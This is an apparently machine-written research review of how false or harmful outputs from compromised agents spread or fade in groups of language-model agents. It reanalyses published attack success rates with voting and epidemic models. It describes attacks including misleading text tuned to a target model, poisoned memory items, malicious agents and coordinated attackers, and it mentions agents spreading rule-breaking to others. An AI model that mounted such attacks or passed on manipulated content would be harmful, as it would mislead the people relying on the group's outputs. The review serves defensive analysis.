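# When harmful behaviour fades or spreads in groups of language models: the effect of group size and the share of compromised agents

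## Compromised agents, toxicity, and three ways a group can grow

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write text by training on a great deal of it. An agent is a language model that has its own instructions, and often its own memory, and exchanges messages with other agents. A multi-agent system, or group, is a set of agents that coordinate on a common task. Such groups already handle tasks in finance, defence, energy, social media and personal assistance, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025).

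Agents in a group read what the others write. If somebody tampers with one agent and it starts to push a false or harmful answer, the others may ignore the answer, or they may adopt and repeat it. Some experiments find that larger groups are safer, as one might expect because each agent has less influence, while others find the opposite. These results are hard to compare, partly because the number or proportion of tampered agents usually changes with group size. Researchers also differ in what they count as harm.

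### How a group reaches an output

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as having four parts: the underlying language model, a role, a memory, and external tools such as a web search engine. A map of one-way channels determines which agents can send messages to which others. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of such a group as a series of rounds. After a user asks a question, in each round an agent reads its incoming messages, updates what it currently holds (messages, memory contents, tool results) and writes a response, which its neighbours can use in the next round.

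At the end each agent has its own response, and the group needs a rule for combining them into one output. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared three families of rule. Under a voting rule, the agents vote on the proposed answers. Under a consensus rule, they work towards an answer they agree on. Under a judge rule, one designated agent picks the best proposal. Consensus did better on tests of knowledge, while voting and judging did better on tests of logic, so a designer has reasons to use any of them.

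The final agent that combines reports has a role similar to the judge's. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, study groups with a manager agent, which splits a task into subtasks, sends each subtask to several agents with the same role, and merges their separate responses. Often the manager's language model only summarises these responses. Similarly, *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses a representative agent instructed to combine everyone's views into one conclusion. Summarising does not involve counting how many agents hold each view, so a single forceful report can shape the result.

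The rule for combining agents' responses can matter more than the number of compromised agents. Wang and colleagues placed two malicious agents in a group of ten and changed only how the manager combined the responses. Under existing rules, their attack succeeded on up to 100% of tasks when the attacker knew the most about the system. When the manager instead chose the response most similar to a large enough share of the others, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero.

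Some groups produce no joint output, only what their members say individually. In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) simulate a small town whose inhabitants chat in pairs, then ask each agent multiple-choice questions separately.

### Compromised agents, and how to count them

A compromised agent is one that pushes a harmful or false output because somebody has tampered with its input, instructions, memory or model. False results from its tools can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues list several ways this can happen: a system may include agents from an untrusted supplier, one of the parties running the agents may be malicious, or an intruder may break into the computer running an honest agent.

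Three quantities describe the situation:

- **N**, the group size: all agents, compromised ones included.
- **K**, the harmful count: the number of compromised agents.
- **α**, the harmful share: α = K/N.

K covers only the agents that someone tampered with. It leaves out honest agents that adopt the false answer later, which Zhou and colleagues call infected agents. An infected agent was never under the attacker's control and answered correctly at the start, but answers wrongly after some number of rounds. The distinction matters because infected agents pass the falsehood on. One of their tests compared a defence that dealt only with the original attackers with one that also dealt with infected agents. After three rounds, attacks through memory succeeded 11% more under the first defence, and attacks through tools 30% more. The number of agents repeating the falsehood can therefore rise during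 an experiment while K stays constant.

The value of N depends on which agents are counted, and so does α. In the main setting of Wang and colleagues, two of the ten agents in one role group are malicious, so α = 20%. But the whole system has four role groups, and if each holds ten agents, the share across the system is 5%, not counting the manager. The 20% figure is more useful for the subtask under attack, where those ten responses compete directly, while the 5% figure is a better measure of how much of the system the attacker has had to reach.

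Men and colleagues give some honest agents the correct information and leave others with nothing relevant in memory, and they vary the proportions. Two groups with the same K, N and α can therefore differ greatly in how many agents know enough to contradict a lie.

### Three things called toxicity

In ordinary English a toxic message is an abusive one. Research on groups of agents uses the word for at least three things.

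**A false item in memory.** In Men and colleagues' town, each agent has its own memory. When one agent asks another a question, the second searches its memory for the item most similar to the question and answers from that. An item is toxic if the search finds it easily and it then leads the model to a wrong answer. A false item does no damage if the search never finds it or the model disregards it. The toxic items are politely worded, such as one that praises the tacos of the wrong food truck.

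In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mostly ask groups to decide whether a request is harmful or safe. The attacker succeeds if the group declares a harmful request safe. Other tasks in the study don't involve harmful content. In one, the attacker tries to make the group read a favourable film review as unfavourable. Toxicity here means how often the attacker gets the group to reach the wrong verdict.

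In its everyday sense, toxicity means hostile language, and *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to measure it. One agent is told to respond with hostility, while the agents after it are neutrally instructed to behave as engaged users. An automatic classifier scores each message between 0 and 1. A matching run starts with a constructive agent instead, so any difference between the two runs' later messages must come from the hostile start.

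A polite message can spread a falsehood through a whole group, and a group can reach the right verdict while its members insult each other. A finding that hostility dies out after a few replies is therefore little evidence about whether a false claim would die out too.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most of these experiments measure an attack success rate, which is the percentage of trials, or of agents' answers, that end in the harmful or false output. The details vary widely between studies.

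Men and colleagues measure the proportion of agents' answers that match the attacker's false one after a given number of rounds, and use the highest proportion from any round as the final figure. A town that was badly misled and then recovered would still score high. The percentages they report for towns of 20 are all multiples of 1/95, which fits nineteen clean agents with five questions each, so the attacker's own answers evidently aren't counted. If they were, they would make up a sixth of the answers in a town of six.

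Liu and colleagues score attacks by the verdicts agents reach. An attack that aims at a particular answer succeeds in a group of two only if both agents settle on that answer, but in larger groups a majority is enough. The rule therefore changes between two agents and three, which is where a series of growing groups begins. Liu and colleagues also run a looser version in which any wrong verdict counts as a success. Wang and colleagues measure the fraction of user tasks on which the final solution meets the attacker's goal, as judged by a language model.

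The share of false answers in a group can differ greatly from the share of false majority verdicts. If seven of fifteen agents give the false answer in every trial, 47% of answers are false but none of the majority verdicts are. If an eighth agent also gives it in every trial, the share of false answers rises to 53% and the share of false verdicts to 100%.

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) tests a financial system of seven specialist agents. It counts an attack as successful if the tampering takes effect and the system completes its response without any defence stopping it, whether or not the final decision is wrong. It measures the spread of harm separately, dividing the harm across all participating agents by the harm in the attacked ones, and calls this ratio harm amplification. In these tests, tampering with a single specialist gave the strongest amplification, whereas corrupting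 the information that all agents share gave the highest success rate. The ratio compares harm within a group of fixed size.

### Fixed number, fixed share, fixed size

Because α = K/N, nobody can enlarge a group that contains compromised agents and leave everything else as it was. An experimenter who adds agents can keep K where it is, and then the share falls. The alternative is to add compromised agents in proportion, and then their number rises. It is also possible to leave the group at one size and compromise more of it. These make three different experiments:

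- **Fixed number:** K stays the same and N rises. Every newcomer is honest, and α shrinks towards zero.
- **Fixed share:** α stays the same and N rises, so K = αN rises in step.
- **Fixed size:** N stays the same and K rises, and α rises with it. Strictly speaking the group does not grow here; only its compromised part does.

Three groups from Liu and colleagues' experiments show the difference. The last two columns are calculated for a majority vote in which all the compromised agents vote for the false answer.

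| Group | Harmful share α | Votes needed for a majority | Honest agents who must also vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 33.3% | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 1 of 101 | 1.0% | 51 | 50 of 100 |
| 5 of 15 | 33.3% | 8 | 3 of 10 |

Going from 1 compromised agent in a group of 3 to 1 in a group of 101 is a fixed-number experiment. Going from 1 in a group of 3 to 5 in a group of 15 is a fixed-share experiment. A fixed-size experiment would keep the group at 15 agents and increase the number of compromised agents from 1 to 5.

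In general, the attacker needs ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 − K of the N − K honest agents, where ⌊N/2⌋ is half of N, rounded down. With one compromised agent and an odd number of agents, this is exactly half of the honest ones. The number that must err in the same trial grows with group size, from one in the group of three to fifty in the group of 101. Fifty simultaneous errors are far less likely than one if honest agents err independently, but the difference may be much smaller if they copy one another.

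When one third of the agents are compromised, the attacker needs half of the honest agents to go wrong in a group of three, three tenths in a group of fifteen, and a fraction approaching a quarter in very large groups. So fixing the compromised share does not keep the attacker's task constant either. Whether the larger group is easier to mislead depends on how often its honest members go wrong and whether they tend to do so together.

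The choice of sizes can rule out one of the experiments. Men and colleagues put one attacker into towns of 6, 20 and 100 agents, a fixed-number design in which α falls from 16.7% to 5% and then 1%. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) varies both quantities in a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation pays best but only if enough players join in. Groups of two have zero or one corrupted agents, groups of three have one or two, and groups of five have one to four. This allows fixed-size comparisons, especially among the groups of five, but not fixed-share comparisons, because no share occurs at two different sizes. The paper presents its comparisons across shares as descriptive, partly because the groups of three and five have no matching runs with every agent honest.

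### Disappearance and amplification

Men and colleagues introduced the term "toxicity disappearing" in October 2024 to describe how a poisoned message becomes harder to retrieve and less misleading as agents pass it on. In September 2025 Liu and colleagues contrasted this with "toxicity amplification". They found that attack success fell as the group grew around one manipulated agent, but rose when the group grew with a constant share of manipulated agents. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) uses the older term.

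The two papers use "disappearance" for slightly different processes. For Men and colleagues, a message's harmful influence weakens as it passes from agent to agent, and they use this to explain why ordinary attacks do poorly in large towns. Liu and colleagues apply the word to the attack success rate for a whole group, which can fall because honest votes outnumber a manipulated one, even if the message doesn't weaken along the way. The term "toxicity disappearance" now covers both the weakening of harmful influence as agents pass a message on and its weakening as the group grows. "Toxicity amplification" is the strengthening of that influence through interaction or with group size.

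As a group with compromised agents grows, their influence can either fade or spread. Which happens may depend on which quantity stays fixed, the route messages take, the rule that produces the output, or how readily the agents follow one another. The answer may also depend partly on what the researchers chose to measure.

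## Groups that vote: a fixed number against a fixed share

Liu and colleagues found that attack success rises with group size when the share of compromised agents is fixed. Counting votes can produce almost the same rise even when no agent influences any other, so the rise may not mean that a falsehood spreads more easily in a larger group.

### The labelling experiment

The agents in these groups review requests, such as one for step-by-step instructions on stealing somebody's identity. Each agent labels the request harmful or safe and gives a reason of at most 15 words. Every request in the test is harmful, so "safe" is always the wrong answer. In each round of the discussion that follows, each agent reads the answer of a randomly chosen peer and answers again. It is instructed to keep its conclusion if it still thinks it is right, and otherwise to adjust it. After the last round, a larger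 model, Llama3-70B, reads the answers and determines the group's verdict. The verdict has to be unanimous only in a group of two.

The attacker adds misleading text to the request and tunes it to one language model. The agents that run on this model are the targets and count here as the compromised agents. Liu and colleagues compared their method of producing the text with an older, weaker one. Without added text, pairs of agents called a harmful request safe in 0 to 2.5% of trials.

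The paper does not state outright whether all agents read the altered request or only the targets, but its results imply that all of them do. In one test, the researchers tried text tuned to the model Qwen2 on pairs that contained no Qwen2 agent. The stronger method still succeeded in 4.2% of trials with one pair and 6.3% with another, which could not happen if only targets saw the text. An honest agent that votes "safe" may therefore have learned the wrong answer from a peer or been misled directly by the text.

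### Two opposite trends

In the fixed-number series, Liu and colleagues put one Qwen2 agent into groups otherwise made up of copies of Llama3. The stronger method succeeded in 96.5% of trials with two agents, 64.6% with three, 22.2% with eleven and 9.4% with 101. They attribute the decline to stronger majority voting against a single manipulated agent.

They also tested groups where each agent ran on a different model, and the choice of models mattered at least as much as group size. Groups of three containing Qwen2 ranged from 7.1%, with Guanaco and Vicuna, to 64.6%, with Llama3 and Llama2. A group of six different models had a rate of 13.7%, higher than the 7.6% for Qwen2 and Vicuna alone. Comparing groups of different sizes means little unless the mix of models stays the same.

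The fixed-share test used a different target model, Llama2, with Llama3 and Vicuna as the other agents. The attack success rate rose from 57.5% in a group of three with one target to 72.5% in a group of fifteen with five targets. The weaker method's rate rose from 52.5% to 57.5%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the attacks became "more infectious" as the group grew.

The 15-point rise is more reliable than the 5-point rise, which is not much larger than the variation between runs. The researchers ran each test three times, and the results had a standard deviation of 3 to 5 percentage points.

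### What voting does without any influence

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If the members vote independently and each has the same probability, greater than one half, of picking the correct option, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021, *Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

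The second part follows from the law of large numbers. If members vote independently and each has the same probability of being right, the share of correct votes settles near that probability as the group grows. If the probability is above one half, the majority in a large group is almost sure to be correct. With members who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group of 101.

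*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, a 2024 study of an adversary in a debate, works out the simplest case in an appendix. One agent always votes wrongly, so the correct answer wins only if the other agents supply a majority of the whole group's votes. In a group of three, both honest agents have to be right. If each is right with probability p, this implies that accuracy falls to p², from p³ + 3p²(1 − p) without the adversary.

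The difference is 2p²(1 − p), which peaks at 29.6 percentage points when p is two thirds. A single adversary can therefore greatly reduce a small group's accuracy without persuading anybody. *MADBench*, a benchmark by a different team (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the 2024 study measured losses of between 10 and nearly 40 points in three-agent debates. Vote counting alone could explain much of that range, but not a loss close to 40 points, at least if the agents are equally accurate and err independently.

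The same reasoning gives a prediction for any group. Suppose all K compromised agents vote for the false answer, and each of the N − K honest agents does so with probability r, independently of the rest. The attacker needs h = ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 − K honest votes. The probability of getting at least that many is

P = Σ C(N − K, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(N − K − j), summed from j = h to j = N − K,

where C(N − K, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents out of N − K. This is the independent-vote baseline: the success rate to expect if no influence spreads between the agents.

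The baseline can fall or rise with group size, and a simple condition decides which happens in very large groups. On average the false answer gets a share α + (1 − α)r of all votes. If this exceeds one half, the attacker's chance of winning approaches 100% as the group grows, and if it is below one half, the chance approaches zero. The dividing line is

r = (½ − α) / (1 − α).

When the number of compromised agents is fixed, their share α shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and the error threshold for honest agents rises towards one half. The attack then fades as long as honest agents are right more often than wrong. When a third of the agents are compromised, the threshold is one quarter, so honest agents that err 35% of the time are too unreliable to resist the attack in a large group, even though each is usually right. This threshold follows from arithmetic alone, unlike the tipping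 shares at which agents change their minds because of what others say.

### Does the fixed-share rise need contagion?

Liu and colleagues did not compare their fixed-share results with an independent-vote baseline, but the published figures are enough to calculate one.

In the group of three, one target votes "safe" and the attacker needs at least one of the two other agents. The observed rate of 57.5% gives

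1 − (1 − r)² = 0.575, so (1 − r)² = 0.425 and r ≈ 0.348.

In the group of fifteen, five targets vote "safe" and the attacker needs at least three of the ten others to err. The attack fails if none, one or two of them err. With r = 0.348, the probabilities are 1.4%, 7.4% and 17.8%, a total of 26.6%. The predicted success rate is therefore 73.4%, and the observed rate was 72.5%.

The attack can therefore succeed more often in a larger group without becoming more infectious. In the larger group, the attacker has five certain votes and needs three more from the other ten members. On average, about three and a half of those ten will err, and falling short by chance becomes less likely as the group grows, if the share of targets stays the same. In a group of 99 with 33 targets, the same calculation gives the attacker roughly a 95% chance of winning the vote.

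For the weaker method, the rate of 52.5% in the group of three gives r ≈ 0.311. With that value, independent voting would produce a rate of about 65% in a group of fifteen, but the observed rate rose only to 57.5%.

Both predictions for fifteen agents are imprecise, including the one that closely matched the observed rate. If the true rate in groups of three is within one standard deviation of the measured rate, the prediction could be anywhere from 67% to 80% for the stronger method and from 58% to 71% for the weaker one. The observed rate for the weaker method is just below that range.

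The baseline's value of r comes from three-agent groups that had already held a discussion, so it includes any persuasion among those agents. The calculation therefore tests only whether growth from three agents to fifteen had any further effect.

Extra contagion in the larger group is less likely than it may seem, because each agent reads a randomly chosen peer. An honest agent has a 50% chance of drawing the target in the group of three, but a 36% chance (5 in 14) of drawing one of the five targets in the group of fifteen. Any additional spread would therefore have to come through honest agents who had already adopted the false answer.

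### Unequal and correlated votes

The calculation assumes that all honest agents are equally easy to mislead and that their errors are unrelated. Both assumptions are unrealistic, and relaxing either lowers the prediction.

In pairs with a Llama2 target, the stronger method succeeded in 43.8% of trials with Llama3 but only 13.9% with Vicuna. If the same ratio holds in the group of three, an r of about 0.50 for Llama3 and 0.16 for Vicuna reproduces the 57.5%. If the larger group has five agents of each model (the paper doesn't give the split), the prediction drops from 73% to 70%. It drops because the two values average 0.33, slightly less than 0.348, so fewer of the ten agents are expected to err.

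The targets may not be perfectly reliable either. Two Llama2 agents settled on the false answer in 87.5% of trials, or about 93.5% for each agent if their errors are independent. Allowing for this, the prediction is 71%.

Correlation between votes matters more. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because their votes have common causes such as shared evidence. In the labelling experiment, all agents read the same altered request. Some requests are probably convincing to nearly every agent and others to hardly any.

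If honest agents erred with probability 0.8 on half of the requests and 0.1 on the other half, the attack on a group of three would succeed on 96% of the first half and 19% of the second, an average of 57.5%. In the group of fifteen, it would succeed on practically all of the first half but only 7% of the second, and the average would fall to 53.5%. A larger group more reliably reaches the outcome its members already lean towards. With requests this divided, the attack's success rate would therefore no longer rise with group size when the share of compromised agents is fixed.

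We don't know how strong this correlation is in Liu and colleagues' groups, but measurements on other models suggest it can be considerable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 items to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they exchanged no messages. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

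Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall from independent voting, so the models evidently share mistakes for other reasons too.

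The table shows the prediction for the group of fifteen under each assumption. In every row, r is fitted to the observed result for the group of three. In the last calculated row, each request has its own r, drawn from a beta distribution that makes the errors of two honest agents as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges.

| Assumption | Stronger method | Weaker method |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent honest agents | 73% | 65% |
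| Llama3 easier to mislead than Vicuna | 70% | 63% |
| Targets sometimes resist | 71% | 61% |
| Honest agents' errors correlated at 0.39 | 62% | 56% |
| *Observed by Liu and colleagues* | *72.5%* | *57.5%* |

Correlated votes are enough to explain the weaker method's result, but they leave about ten points of the stronger method's result unexplained. Those ten points could come from contagion, from noise, or from errors being less correlated in these groups than in Kohli's panel. The fixed-share experiment is good evidence that a larger group can be easier to mislead when the compromised share stays the same, but weak evidence that influence spreads better in a larger group.

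Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, recommend the same caution for panels of AI advisers in general. They use independent voting as a baseline for how often a panel should split, and note that easy questions or advisers of unequal accuracy can make real panels split at a different rate. Only a difference that remains after adjusting for both is evidence that the advisers' votes depend on one another, and even then shared training can be the cause.

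A more direct test would have the same fifteen agents vote on the same altered requests without discussion. If they called 72% of the requests safe, the discussion would have contributed nothing. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### The fixed-number series does not fit so well

The same baseline can be used for the single Qwen2 target among copies of Llama3. The 64.6% rate in the group of three gives r ≈ 0.405, which determines the other figures in the last column.

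| Group size | Stronger method | Weaker method | Independent votes (r = 0.405) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5% | 72.9% | – |
| 3 | 64.6% | 54.9% | 64.6% (fitted) |
| 4 | 54.9% | 39.6% | 36% |
| 6 | 35.4% | 30.6% | 33% |
| 11 | 22.2% | 14.6% | 38% |
| 21 | 13.9% | 9.8% | 26% |
| 51 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 11% |
| 101 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 3% |

The baseline gets the general direction right: one certain vote matters less and less. But the details are wrong. Success with the stronger method fell much faster than predicted up to 21 agents and then almost levelled off, so that at 101 agents it was nearly three times the prediction. No single value of r fits the series. It would have to be 0.53 for four agents, 0.34 for eleven and 0.43 for 101. (The predictions for four and six agents are low partly because a tie does not count as a majority.)

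Influence between agents could explain the early drop. In a pair, the Llama3 agent can read only the target's answer, and it ended up agreeing with the target in 96.5% of trials. A group of three failed in only 64.6% of trials, though it would have failed almost every time if its Llama3 agents had been as easy to mislead. In that group, each Llama3 agent had a one-in-two chance of reading the target's answer instead of the other Llama3 agent's. That chance falls to one in ten with eleven agents and one in a hundred with 101. So r probably falls as the group grows, because honest agents read the target's arguments less often.

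This is better evidence of real influence than the fixed-share result, and it suggests that harmful behaviour fades as groups grow. The target seems to sway its neighbours, but a lone target reaches a smaller part of a larger group in each round. However, the rule for success also changes between two agents and three, so group size may not explain the whole result. The fixed-share test also gave a puzzling result between two agents and three. With the weaker method, a Llama2 target won over Llama3 in 12.9% of pairs and Vicuna in 6.4%, which would give about 18% for the three together if votes were independent. The observed rate was 52.5%. Rates from pairs therefore predict rates in larger groups poorly, and can be too high or too low.

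Correlated votes would produce the levelling-off seen among large groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a version of the jury theorem in which the evidence is sometimes misleading, so that most voters get those cases wrong. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the proportion of cases in which the evidence favours the right answer, plus half of any cases in which it favours neither answer. If the altered text misleads Llama3 more often than not on about 9% of requests, the success rate would stop falling at around 9%, no matter how many copies of Llama3 joined the group. In groups that large, the target would have almost no effect on the result, and the text itself would cause the failures.

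*MAD-Spear* (2025), a study of an attack that exploits agents' conformity, found no loss of effect when the malicious share of a debating group fell from one in four to one in six. Its analysis contrasts this with classical fault-tolerant computing, where a smaller malicious share makes a system easier to protect. The result need not contradict the decline, because independent voting predicts little change over such a small step. If honest agents err with probability 0.4, one attacker wins a majority in 35% of trials in a group of four and 32% in a group of six. The result is also little evidence about groups of eleven or more, where the decline in the labelling experiment was steep.

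### Two sizes, small models and newer tests

The evidence for amplification at a fixed share comes from two group sizes, one mix of models and one task. Two sizes are too few to show whether the success rate keeps rising, levels off or falls as groups grow. Testing larger groups would help distinguish between the explanations. If votes are independent and equal, the success rate should be near 95% at 99 agents, whereas divided requests would keep it well below that.

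All the agents in these two series run on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Bigger models of the same generation did not do clearly better. In pairs with a Qwen2 target, Liu and colleagues measured 57.6% for the smallest Llama2 and 60.4% for the largest, which has ten times as many parameters. For Llama3, they measured 96.5% for the smallest model and 89.6% for the largest.

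*Persuasion from Within* (2026) is the closest test of group size on a newer model. It places one trained attacker among honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, keeps the number of attackers fixed as the group grows, and measures harm as the honest agents' failure to agree. After 50 rounds under attack, groups with four honest agents had reached consensus in 35% of runs, and groups with eight in 38%. Without an attacker, 52 to 65% of runs ended in consensus, depending on group size. The attack did not weaken as the share of attackers fell from one in five to one in nine, and its effect did not change steadily with group size. The outcome is not decided by majority vote, so extra honest agents cannot simply outvote the attacker.

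*MADBench* kept the group at five agents and varied the number of compromised ones. Each agent reads the answers of all the others, and another agent then decides the final answer. The attack success rate is the percentage of tasks the group gets wrong under attack, out of those it answers correctly without one. With GPT-4o agents, the rate was 14.8% with one compromised agent, 17.0% with two and 28.3% with three that all pushed the same wrong answer. Those three would have won every majority vote, so the deciding agent evidently considered the evidence behind the answers as well as their number.

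Coordination also made attacks more effective. When the three compromised agents chose their wrong answers separately, they succeeded only 11.3% of the time. Newer models resisted three coordinated attackers far better, with attack success rates of 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates would be consistent with 4 successful attacks in 58 tasks and 2 in 61, so the difference between them means little, but the improvement on GPT-4o is large.

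In every *MADBench* configuration, at most 3.3% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one during the debate. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* found a stronger effect on a single representative agent, whose accuracy fell consistently as the number of adversaries grew. How much agents influence one another depends on the set-up, and an agent that has to summarise everyone's views may be easier to sway than one that defends its own.

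Neither of these studies repeats the fixed-share comparison, and better models could well change its outcome. When agents vote independently and a third of them are compromised, voting favours the attacker in large groups only if honest agents are wrong more than a quarter of the time. If they were wrong 3% of the time, the attack would succeed in 5.9% of trials in a group of three and 0.3% in a group of fifteen.

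## How harmful messages weaken or copy themselves as they are passed on

In many groups, an honest agent can learn a falsehood only from another agent, which may have heard it second-hand. Each agent along the way rewords the falsehood, and how far it spreads depends on what happens to it each time it is passed on. Vote counts leave out this process because they take each agent's answer as given.

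### One hand-off, step by step

In the simulated town of Men and colleagues, one agent asks a random question, and its partner finds the closest match in its own memory and answers in its own words. The first agent stores the answer, and the two swap roles. A falsehood in the partner's memory can drop out at any of these steps. The question may be about something else, or a true item in the partner's memory may match it better. Even if the search finds the false item, the model may ignore it or leave out the part that matters. A false answer that reaches the first agent's memory spreads further only if a later search finds it.

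Men and colleagues measured how rewording a poisoned item affects how easily searches find it and how well it misleads a model. They had the model answer a question using the poisoned item, used the answer as the next item, and repeated this for six steps. For comparison, they scored a correct item and a neutral one. A poisoned item that scores above the correct one can mislead even an agent that knows the truth, while one that scores between the neutral and correct items can mislead only agents with no relevant knowledge.

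The poisoned item's retrieval strength began above the correct item's, fell to the middle band at the second step, and was below the neutral level from the third step on. Its misleading effect also weakened from the second step, but more slowly, and was still above the neutral level after six steps. So the item faded mainly because searches stopped finding it, and an agent that did find it could still be misled. In groups where agents read each other's messages directly, without searching a memory, the faster decline, in retrieval strength, would not occur.

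Text that led agents to copy it faithfully mostly did not weaken as it was passed on. In towns of 100 agents, it misled them on 85% of questions at its peak.

### One attacker has only so many conversations

Ordinary poisoned items were much less successful in large towns. In towns where any agent could meet any other, the average peak success rate was 97% with 6 agents, 69% with 20 and 32% with 100. Even without an attacker, the rate was 13 to 17%, because some agents pick the false answer by chance or ignorance.

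Most of this decline may have a simpler cause than toxicity disappearing. The attacker answers a question only every other round, which makes 75 answers in 150 rounds, whatever the size of the town. With five questions, a town of N agents has 5(N − 1) combinations of clean agent and question. If each of the attacker's answers lands on a random combination, the proportion it reaches at least once is

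1 − (1 − 1 / (5(N − 1)))^75.

| Town size | Combinations | Reached directly by the attacker | Direct contact plus ordinary errors | Observed peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| 20 | 95 | 55% | 62% | 69% |
| 100 | 495 | 14% | 25% | 32% |

The fourth column assumes that every direct answer misleads its hearer, and that agents the attacker never reached go wrong as often as agents in a town with no attacker. Under these assumptions, second-hand spread accounts for about seven percentage points of the success rate in the two larger towns, or more if some direct answers failed to mislead. The success rate therefore fell mostly because a lone attacker ran out of time to talk to everyone. Second-hand spread added so little because the message decayed as other agents reworded it.

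The evidence for decay is stronger in towns with restricted contact. When Men and colleagues arranged 20 agents in a line or a star, the attack's average success rate was about 20%, only 6 or 7 points above the rate without an attacker. It stopped rising after about 40 rounds, whereas in the open town of the same size it was still rising at round 150. Each of the 19 clean agents is about 5% of that group, so the extra errors are roughly what an attacker would cause by misleading one or two neighbours, and the falsehood seems to have spread little further.

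### New adopters per adopter

Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with the basic reproduction number, which is the number of new infections one infected individual causes when everyone else is still susceptible. An epidemic can grow if this number is above 1, and outbreaks die out if it is below 1. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) explains this threshold and applies the idea to harm in institutions.

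For a falsehood among agents, call an honest agent that currently holds it an adopter. Suppose that in each round an adopter passes the falsehood to k other agents, that the content survives rewording with probability s, and that a listener who receives it intact adopts it with probability a. Each adopter gives the falsehood up with probability δ per round. While adopters are still rare, each one adds k·s·a new adopters per round, less the δ lost to recovery, so their number changes by a factor of 1 + k·s·a − δ. An adopter holds the falsehood for 1/δ rounds on average, so the reproduction number is

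R = k·s·a / δ.

For example, suppose k = 2, a = 0.3 and δ = 0.4. If half of the messages survive rewording, an adopter adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 adopters per round, so R = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If 90% survive, with the other values unchanged, it adds 0.54, so R = 1.35.

If ten agents hold the falsehood when R = 0.75 and its original source has gone, the number falls to about one after 20 rounds. If only one agent holds it when R = 1.35, again without the source, the number grows to about fourteen on average over the same period. Starting with ten times as many adopters puts the spread about 18 rounds ahead when R = 1.35, but cannot sustain it when R = 0.75. The early course of an outbreak therefore depends more on R than on the initial share.

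The initial number of adopters still affects the chance that the message dies out. At R = 1.35, this happens about 63% of the time with a single adopter, but only about 1% of the time with ten. A compromised agent also never recovers, so it keeps starting new chains. With R = 0.75 in this example, one such agent keeps an average of three honest agents misled at any time, whether the group has 100 members or 10,000. As the group grows, the proportion of agents misled therefore falls towards zero if the number of compromised agents is fixed, but stays the same if their share is fixed. Group size alone doesn't amplify the harm here unless it changes R.

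It can do so through k. Agents that meet in pairs have the same number of contacts per round in any group, but an agent whose messages go to everyone has N − 1. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, put the condition for early growth as βρ(A) > δ. Here β is the chance that one agent's output makes a particular reader adopt the error, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom. If everybody reads everybody, ρ(A) = N − 1, so growing the group makes the condition easier to meet. (A one-way chain has ρ(A) = 0 and never meets it, although an error can still travel the whole length of the chain.)

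However, *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of biased messages in different networks, found that dense connections limited the bias. An agent with many contacts also hears from more honest agents, which may make it less likely to adopt any one claim. In the terms used above, a can fall as k rises.

Groups with different kinds of agent need a table of reproduction numbers, one for each pairing of kinds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example with networked agents and more isolated ones. On average, a compromised networked agent compromises 0.75 others of its own kind and 0.40 isolated agents, while a compromised isolated agent compromises 0.45 others of its own kind and 0.55 networked agents. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they can, with a combined reproduction number of 1.09. Better isolation and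 faster removal lower it to 0.38 there, even though none of the four numbers reaches zero.

### How readily agents adopt what they receive

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) apply the epidemic model to agents that break rules while doing their work. They separate the chance that an agent starts to misbehave by itself from the chance that it continues misbehaviour it receives from another agent. In a large system, misbehaviour is likely to start somewhere even if the first chance is very small. If it is one in 10,000 per decision, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent decisions will go wrong. Whether the misbehaviour then spreads or fades depends on R.

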